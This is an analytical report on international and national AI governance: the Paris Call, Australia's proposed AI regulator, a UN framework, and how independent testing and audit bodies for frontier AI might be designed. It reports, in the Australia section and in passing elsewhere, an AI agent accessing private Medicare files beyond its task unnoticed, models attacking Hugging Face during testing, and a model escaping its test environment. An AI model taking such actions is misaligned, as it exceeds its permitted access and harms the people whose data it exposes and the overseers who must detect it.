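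Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. They only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open models.

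The French presidency's announcement specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord in September, while Microsoft joined the Paris Call but not the accord. Developers can choose which voluntary promises to make, and only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. BetaKit questioned how effective the Paris Call's commitments could be without the two countries that lead the AI race.

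The European Union did not sign either. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, it had no official representative at the meeting, even though its AI Act already gives the Commission powers over developers that the signatories did not gain in Paris.

### Australia's route from an incident to a regulator

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data got into government websites, including an old statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and private files. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the private files held general Medicare data and that OpenAI did not notice the breach until August. The company told the government in September by writing to a low-level public email address.

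The government commissioned a rapid review led by the prime minister's department. The Australian AI Safety Institute, the country's member of the international network, took part along with the cybersecurity and intelligence agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not release the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot check how well the recommendations address what went wrong.

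One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A third concerns criminal law, including a possible offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review itself creates no duty to report.

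A reporting deadline would normally start when a company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened the delay between August and September but not the one between June and August. To shorten the earlier delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government also caused some of the delay.

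The ministers went further than the review on the day they published it. They proposed legislation, the Australian AI Standards, for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
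- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

Each duty follows a recommendation that a parliamentary committee had sent to the prime minister on 12 October. The breach therefore sped up and strengthened a case legislators were already making, much as the 2003 blackout did for NERC's supporters.

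A new regulator would enforce the duties, with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would not become the regulator, but would provide it with technical expertise and oversight "as global standards evolve", according to the ministers quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This division lets the institute keep working with developers and foreign partners without punishing anyone itself, and the regulator does not have to build a testing laboratory. The arrangement could also give the international network's guidance legal force, because the Australian institute helped to write the July guidance and could advise the regulator to require companies to follow it. Developers may still become more guarded with the institute if they expect its findings to reach the regulator.

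The government has not published a bill, defined a frontier company or set the penalties. It has also not decided how quickly a company must report or whether its reports could be used against it. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the June breach, because it apparently broke no existing law.

### A UN framework within a year

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". He wanted the framework to be "globally inclusive", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

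Guterres argued partly on grounds of fairness. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that countries affected by AI should have a voice in decisions about it, and that they have unequal means to deal with its dangers. The summit's declaration concentrated on those means. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs.

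Guterres cannot force governments to negotiate. His timetable, which runs to November 2027, is the only part of the proposal that others can easily check.

### Legitimacy and diluted promises

People who favour wide membership can point to the Medicare breach. The agent belonged to an American company, and Australia had to rely on that company to learn what had happened. A system that shared warnings only among the countries with leading labs would have left out Australia and most of the world. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) warns of another cost of leaving governments out. In its view, the Council of Europe's AI treaty might bind its parties more firmly than a summit declaration, but it could repel governments that saw it as the product of a "closed shop".

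The opposing view is that each additional signatory brings objections, until the text commits nobody to anything. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 looks like the clearest example. Its final statement had 62 signatories, including China, and Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* criticised it for stopping short of concrete measures. But France had already rebranded the meeting as an "action" summit about innovation and investment, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes organisations holding their sessions on safety in hotels around the city. The agenda may therefore have weakened the text more than the number of signatories did.

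| | Who agreed | What they agreed on testing | Deadline or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network's guidance, July 2026 | Ten members | Shared methods for automated tests | None |
| September statement | 20 countries and the European Commission, at launch | A demand that companies make testing before release mandatory | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
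| Australian proposal, November 2026 | One government | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Penalties, not yet defined |

Comparing the September statement with the Paris Call suggests that who has to agree matters more than how many do. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. In September, with no companies among the signatories, they demanded mandatory testing. Seven weeks later, in a smaller group that included the developers, they accepted testing where appropriate. The companies did make some promises of their own, which the September leaders could not make for them. Two declarations are little evidence, but they fit the experience of the Partnership on AI, where corporate members were unlikely to back bans on their own products.

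Narrowing the subject is another way to reach agreement. The network's ten members, including the United States, agreed on detailed technical advice by leaving out agents and red-teaming. A wide group could probably agree on similarly modest tasks, such as common categories for incidents, without weakening anyone's legal duties.

LaForge and Orr propose that governments without leading labs, such as those of India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members, could impose stricter duties by making access to their combined markets depend on testing and independent audits. FATF, the task force against money laundering, worked in a similar way, because countries outside it needed access to major financial centres. Australia's proposal already applies to any frontier company that wants to operate there, but a large developer could leave one country more easily than a group of them. The group would have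 to agree on a single set of rules, which the September signatories have not attempted.

None of this would bring in the United States or China, which The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls the global leaders in AI. The two governments pledged in September to hold further bilateral talks on AI safety. The next large meeting on the subject is the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. Britain did not sign the September statement and is not on Canada's list of Paris Call signatories, but it also plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China.

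## Design choices that shape growth, and how far the precedents apply

Unlike the signatories of a declaration, the founders of a joint body must decide who may join, who pays, who votes, what members must reveal and how they can leave. These choices can shape the body's growth for decades, because the firms that benefit from them will resist changing them. The stockbrokers' association, for example, let market makers gain influence over its disciplinary work, and that influence declined only after an SEC investigation.

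### Who joins, who pays and who votes

An admission test can pick out trustworthy members or cover the firms that pose the most risk, but doing both is hard. The Frontier Model Forum asks applicants to show that their safety reviews can delay a release. This keeps its discussions among firms with similar practices, but the Forum has added only two members since 2023, and careless developers stay outside. Hassabis's proposed body would cover any developer whose model reached a set score. That would include careless firms, but only a law could make them comply. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models in use, explains that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that stays out or someone who modifies an open model. The paper rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of its four scenarios.

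Member fees let a body grow without asking a legislature for money, but they also make it depend on the firms it checks. Congress reduced this problem for NERC in 2005 by having it spread its costs among electricity users. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests paying AI assessors from a fund run by an independent non-profit. It cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the developers' own Forum has since taken over that fund from its outside manager, so it no longer has this safeguard.

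Board seats affect how willing members are to admit others. Each firm in the Forum has one seat, so every newcomer reduces the influence of the rest. If the board decided by majority, four new members and two of the present six could outvote the other four. FINRA fixes the number of seats for each kind of governor, so it can admit hundreds of firms without changing the balance. FATF could likewise spread its standards widely because only its 40 full members decide on them, but most of the countries that apply the standards have little say.

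### Access, confidentiality and leaving

If developers can refuse access, a testing body may sign up more of them without learning much more. In 2025 the US testing centre authorised Scale AI to test models for a wider range of developers. Those developers could choose whether to share the results with government institutes, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, so a developer could keep a bad result private.

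The EU's code of practice goes further and expects developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Evaluators also need enough time before a release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding and require companies to share information. A developer could not then pass by withholding information that would have made it fail.

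Legal protection for shared information affects which tasks a body can add. The 2015 US law protects warnings about cyberattacks, so firms can share those more easily than warnings about biological risks. A body that relies on that law will probably expand first into more kinds of cyber threat.

The same law shows that an expiry date does harm when it applies to legal protection, because a company deciding whether to report a flaw needs to know that the protection will still exist next year. FATF's fixed terms, by contrast, gave its members regular chances to question its priorities, and they kept renewing it. Founders could therefore put an expiry date on a body's mandate but permanently protect information already handed over.

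Voluntary bodies also need a clear trigger for making their rules compulsory. A fixed date may arrive before the tests are good enough. If the trigger is a judgement that the tests have become reliable, firms that help fund the tests have a reason to keep finding faults. Waiting for an accident means someone gets hurt first, and even then the law may not change. One compromise is to set a date by which the government must either make the rules compulsory or publish its reasons for waiting.

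Members should also lose something if they leave. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that an agreement among frontier laboratories does not bind them. Brokers who left risked losing their trade discount, and nuclear operators who left risked losing their insurance. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded the audit institute AVERI, expects insurers and large customers to put similar pressure on AI developers. Insurers could refuse to cover a business that relied on an unaudited model.

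A supervising regulator makes the other design choices more credible. It can hear a small firm's appeal, stop members from using safety rules to limit competition, and act when the body neglects its work. Supervision can also make a body easier to expand, because legislators may be more willing to give it powers if a public official can overrule its decisions.

### The cases compared

The table compares bodies by their early terms and what changed afterwards. The entries on cost are rough judgements.

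| Body | Who could join | Could it check members? | Cost of staying out | Regulator behind it | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbrokers' association, 1939 | Nearly all brokers | Yes | High | SEC | Membership became compulsory |
| NERC, 1968 | Utilities | Weakly | Low | None | Its standards became binding |
| INPO, 1979 | Nuclear operators | Yes | High | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operators copied it abroad |
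| FATF, 1989 | Selected governments | Yes, from 1991 | Low until 2000 | None | More members, more tasks, no expiry date |
| FS-ISAC, 1999 | Financial firms that pay | No | Loss of warnings | None | About 5,000 member firms |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Many kinds of organisation | No | Low | None | About 140 partners |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Developers that pass a conduct test | No | Loss of warnings | None | Six members |
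| US testing agreements, 2024 | Developers, one at a time | Their models only | Low | None | Five developers, but no published assessments since June 2026 |

FS-ISAC and the Partnership on AI grew far more in membership than in authority. Neither could check on its members, which helps explain why joining was easy. INPO had strong power over its members from early on because it could inspect them and they could not realistically leave. NERC gained authority without either advantage, but only after a huge blackout and with legislation ready in Congress. So nothing in the table suggests that a body with many members will gain power over them in time.

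### Starting small or starting wide

Some political scientists favor starting with a few committed members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that international agreements that start with a few states and grow large tend to end up demanding more of their members than those that start with many.

For example, five AI developers might prefer testing standards of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3, where a higher number is stricter. If all five found the body and each has a veto, they settle at 3, because the least strict firm can block anything higher. If only the first three found it, with the same veto rule, they settle at 7.

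The other two firms must then accept that standard or stay out. Suppose a firm that joins loses points equal to the gap between the standard and its own preference, and gains 1.5 points for each existing member. The fourth firm loses 3 points and gains 4.5, so it joins. The fifth loses 4 but gains 6, because there are now four members, so it joins too. The standard stays at 7 because the founders can veto any attempt to lower it.

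The result changes if membership brings a flat 1.5 points however many firms belong:

| Benefit of joining | Fourth firm (prefers 4) | Fifth firm (prefers 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points per existing member | Pays 3, gains 4.5, joins | Pays 4, gains 6, joins | Five firms at 7 |
| 1.5 points in total | Pays 3, gains 1.5, stays out | Pays 4, gains 1.5, stays out | Three firms at 7 |

With a flat benefit, the founders would have to lower the standard to 5.5 to attract the fourth firm and to 4.5 to attract the fifth as well. Even 4.5 is stricter than the 3 that all five firms would have agreed on at the start.

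The order of admission can also matter. If each existing member were worth 1.2 points to a firm that joined, the fifth firm would not join a body of three, since it would gain 3.6 points and lose 4. But the fourth firm would lose only 3, so it would join, and the fifth would then gain 4.8 and follow. The founders would therefore do best to approach the firm closest to their own views first.

Sharing warnings tends to become more useful as membership grows, because each new member may discover flaws that the others have missed. The gain shrinks if members stop being frank as the group expands. The benefit of testing depends less on membership size, because a developer learns much the same about its own model however many other firms take part. A testing body may therefore stay small unless customers or insurers begin to expect its approval.

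### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the case for starting small depends on an often unstated assumption that every member must follow the same rule. He gives the example of 11 states that share a body of water and prefer different levels of pollution. If they vote on a single limit, the state with the middle preference determines the result. With all 11 as members, that is the sixth strictest state. If only the five strictest join, it is the third strictest, and the limit is lower.

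Many agreements allow different limits for different states. Two states that care about the water can set themselves low limits and let a reluctant third state promise a smaller reduction. All three benefit, because the reluctant state wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing when its neighbors pollute more.

Gilligan then models how states might bargain over such a treaty. In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes the terms.

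| | All five sign | Only the first four sign |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

In this example, the wider agreement is also more demanding, because including the reluctant state lets the proposer ask the other three for larger cuts. The reluctant state's own cut makes the treaty more valuable to them, so they still sign.

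The result relies on a rule that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. In the same example, the fifth state would be better off outside, enjoying the cleaner water without cutting its own pollution, but under this rule it cannot wait while the others go ahead. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. He also mentions real agreements that began with wide membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When it came into force in 1989, its members accounted for 82% of world consumption of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. He accepts that the trade-off returns when a single policy is unavoidable, as with Europe's common currency.

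An AI body will probably need some rules that are uniform and others that vary between members. A pass mark for releasing a model, like a currency, should be the same for every developer that uses it, because a certificate is of little use to customers if its meaning depends on the developer. Members could more easily differ in how much access they give testers, how quickly they report incidents and how often they hire an auditor. A body could therefore admit many firms for reporting while a smaller group sets and applies a strict pass mark.

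Competition makes Gilligan's model harder to apply to AI developers. A state in the model dislikes its neighbor's pollution but does not lose customers to that neighbor. An AI developer with strict duties might lose business to a rival with lighter ones, so it might refuse to sign unless the rival accepted the same terms.

Later research has moved away from a simple choice between broad and demanding agreements. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue that agreements can be demanding in several ways, so ranking them on one scale is probably misleading. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect large groups to make less demanding first trade agreements because their members want different things, but they do not expect this in follow-up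 agreements. An AI body that starts with many members and weak commitments could therefore still adopt stricter ones in a second agreement.

Governments can also negotiate with each developer separately instead of using a common text. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that separate agreements can be tailored to each party's costs but take more negotiating, while a common agreement offers everyone the same terms whether or not they need them. The US testing centre could manage separate terms with five developers. NIST used a standard contract for its consortium of 280 organisations because nothing else was practical at that scale.

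### Settling the main choices at the start

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that a FINRA-style body for AI should settle its main design questions before it opens, and warn that a badly designed body may need rebuilding after its first crisis of confidence. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST.

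Their main proposal is to split the work into three parts with separate money:

- **Specification:** deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, with no money from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure:** building shared testing tools, which the companies would fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation:** testing the models, which public-interest institutions would do. The authors suggest pairing an organisation with experience of classified research, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

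One proposal compares a body that depends on the firms it evaluates to the credit-rating agencies, which earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under this proposal, AI companies could pay for a computer system that runs tests but could not use the payment to influence what counts as passing. Comparable tools would let a government laboratory and a non-profit check each other's results.

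Under the proposal, a company would commit money and model access in the same multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw one while continuing the other. That access would include systems the company uses internally but has not released. The proposal also calls for rules on secret findings before the first one appears. The public would see an overall rating, the developer would see detailed results, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous details. A small group of cleared officials could tell evaluators about real threats, but the government would not write the tests.

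The plan does not identify a source of neutral funding. Congress gives the existing testing centre little money, and wealthy donors have interests of their own. If the three parts are separate, people who write specifications without ever testing a model may also ask for things that testers cannot measure. The parts would therefore need to exchange staff or hold regular joint reviews.

Founders cannot foresee every problem either. The stockbrokers' association started a stock market 32 years after it registered, and the worst conflict of interest in its history grew out of that decision. The case for deciding early is strongest for money, votes and access, because members will defend these once they have them. Testing methods should stay open to revision. Nguyen and colleagues would have the body's charter require such revision and state that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence.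 They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, because foreign governments may not accept certificates from a body that only American companies and officials control.

### A clearinghouse to choose the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, focuses on the relationship between developers and their auditors. Today a developer either tests its own model or chooses the firm that tests it. An auditor that reports a serious fault may not get the next contract.

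Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opted in and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor that wrote a damaging report about a developer would then depend on the clearinghouse, not the developer, for its next assignment. The fees would also give new auditing firms a steadier income.

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose this partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions that, in their view, will weaken the expertise and independence of federal agencies. They want Congress to make sure agencies can still supervise private auditors. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so a president who wanted lenient audits might try to influence which firms it accredits. And because the fee is voluntary, a developer that disliked its assigned auditors could leave.

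Accreditation has to begin before anyone knows exactly what a good AI auditor does. Strict standards could exclude the small non-profits that have much of the experience, while loose ones could admit consultants who have never tested a frontier model. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, recorded earlier calls for the training, standardisation and accreditation of AI auditors.

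An audit by a well-qualified auditor can still address the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behaved. The Center warns that badly designed assessments could protect companies more than the public.

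### Who counts as independent

The developers that signed Trump's accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and people in Washington disagree about who is qualified. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026, Axios) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, partly for its links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a serious danger.

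One of the lead outside investigators of that breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees understand the models best.

METR takes no payment from the labs, but it states on its website that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A commercial firm can have a more direct conflict. NPR reports that Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Neither firm's press release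 about the evaluation work addressed this.

Some critics suspect evaluators of being too hostile to AI, while others think their work makes AI companies look safer than they are. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that evaluation, a flagship project of people worried about extinction, ended up helping those companies.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* distinguishes financial conflicts of interest, which evaluators can manage by disclosing them or withdrawing from a case, from political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to identify and contain. Withdrawal is also hard to require in a small field, because excluding everyone who had worked for a leading lab, or was related to someone there, might leave too few people who know how to test its models. A body could instead publish each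 evaluator's ties and have a second team with different ties repeat the most important tests.

Evaluators also need a lab's employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. A rule that guarantees access to a model does not settle what a lab's engineers may tell a tester, so founders could spell that out in the access agreement.

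### Why the famous precedents mislead

People planning AI bodies usually point to organisations that survived and became powerful. Suppose 20 industries set up voluntary bodies and three of these later gained legal force. Someone who studied only those three might conclude that voluntary bodies tend to become regulators, even though the other 17 did not. Nobody has a complete list of such bodies, so the real proportion is unknown. Organisations that close after a few years leave fewer records and rarely get a written history.

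Some better-known efforts failed too. Investment advisers never got a self-regulatory organisation, even though FINRA was available as a model. The US government closed its Cyber Safety Review Board with a memo. Several large blackouts produced only voluntary measures before the 2003 blackout led to binding standards for the grid. A plan for AI should therefore explain why it would succeed when most such efforts may have failed.

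The bodies that survived also had more time. The stockbrokers' association existed for 44 years before membership became compulsory, and NERC's board called for mandatory compliance 13 years before Congress granted it. Hassabis suggests updating AI tests about every three months, which would mean about 50 revisions in 13 years.

### Few firms and secret findings

The AI industry is much more concentrated than stockbroking. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare industries using the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. They assume that two AI developers have 25% of the market each and four have 12.5% each, which gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. Their figures are 615 for US securities dealing and 1,500 for nuclear power. Although the AI figure is a rough estimate, it suggests that a large developer would be much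 harder to discipline than a broker.

The stockbrokers' association could expel 61 firms in 1973 because customers had thousands of others to choose from. Expelling an AI developer with a quarter of the market would disrupt many customers, so the threat would be hard to believe. If fees followed market share, the two largest developers would supply half the budget. The nuclear power industry was also concentrated, and INPO still influenced its members, but those members competed less fiercely than AI developers do.

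AI findings can also be more dangerous than a broker's accounts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body that tested unreleased models from every leading lab would quickly hold such information and become a major target for spies. Each new member would add to what spies could steal, so wider membership would require better security as well as more testers.

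The biggest difference may be in measurement. An examiner can check whether a brokerage holds the money its customers think it does, but AI evaluators often cannot tell whether a result will apply outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several AI agents working together, adds more sources of variation at each step.

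Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have the body certify a developer's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day. This suits products that change often. But Responsible Care also judged management practices instead of results, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other firms. A body that certified processes would need to check them against incident records to see whether they worked.

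Financial precedents can still be useful. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI governance can borrow from the rules that followed the 2008 crisis, such as stress tests and safety buffers, as long as someone explicitly translates each tool to AI. A bank stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and an AI equivalent might assess whether a developer could contain a model that had escaped its test environment.

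### What nine other industries suggest

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, eight of them American, including those for aviation, medical software, accounting, online platforms and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They rated each on how uncertain the risks were, how severely outsiders could be harmed, how hard it was to verify a firm's claims and how sensitive the information was. Government bodies did more of the auditing themselves where these ratings and market concentration were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms did most of the work in accounting and in testing radio devices.

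One proposal would divide AI audits in a similar way. Government staff or government-appointed auditors would run the most sensitive model tests, especially those that examine a model's inner workings or its ability to help with weapons. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. The FINRA model therefore suits some of the work a new AI body might do, but is a poor fit for biological weapons tests.

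This division would need many more officials. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an industry like America's would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, based on scaling the staff in other industries to the $25 billion American generative AI market of 2024. Their estimate is 600 to 900 people if AI resembled aviation, and 100 to 200 if it resembled medical devices. They call these figures rough, and a larger industry does not necessarily need proportionally more audits. Even so, the US testing centre's $10 million would pay for only about 50 people if each cost $200,000 a year in salary and equipment.

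The study describes who audits in each industry but not how well the auditing works. It assumes, without proving, that a system works better when the auditor suits the risk. It also draws its cases from established industries, so they are survivors as well.

The history of aviation, health care and several kinds of cybersecurity raises a problem for the current American plans. In those fields, government bodies had continued access to companies' information and used what they learned to write clearer guidelines. Private auditors could then gradually take over some of the work. Hassabis's plan and the three labs' proposed SAFA start with an industry-funded body, at a time when the government's own testing centre has little money and cannot publish its assessments. If private auditors take over before officials have learned how to test these models, the government will struggle to judge the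 auditors' work.
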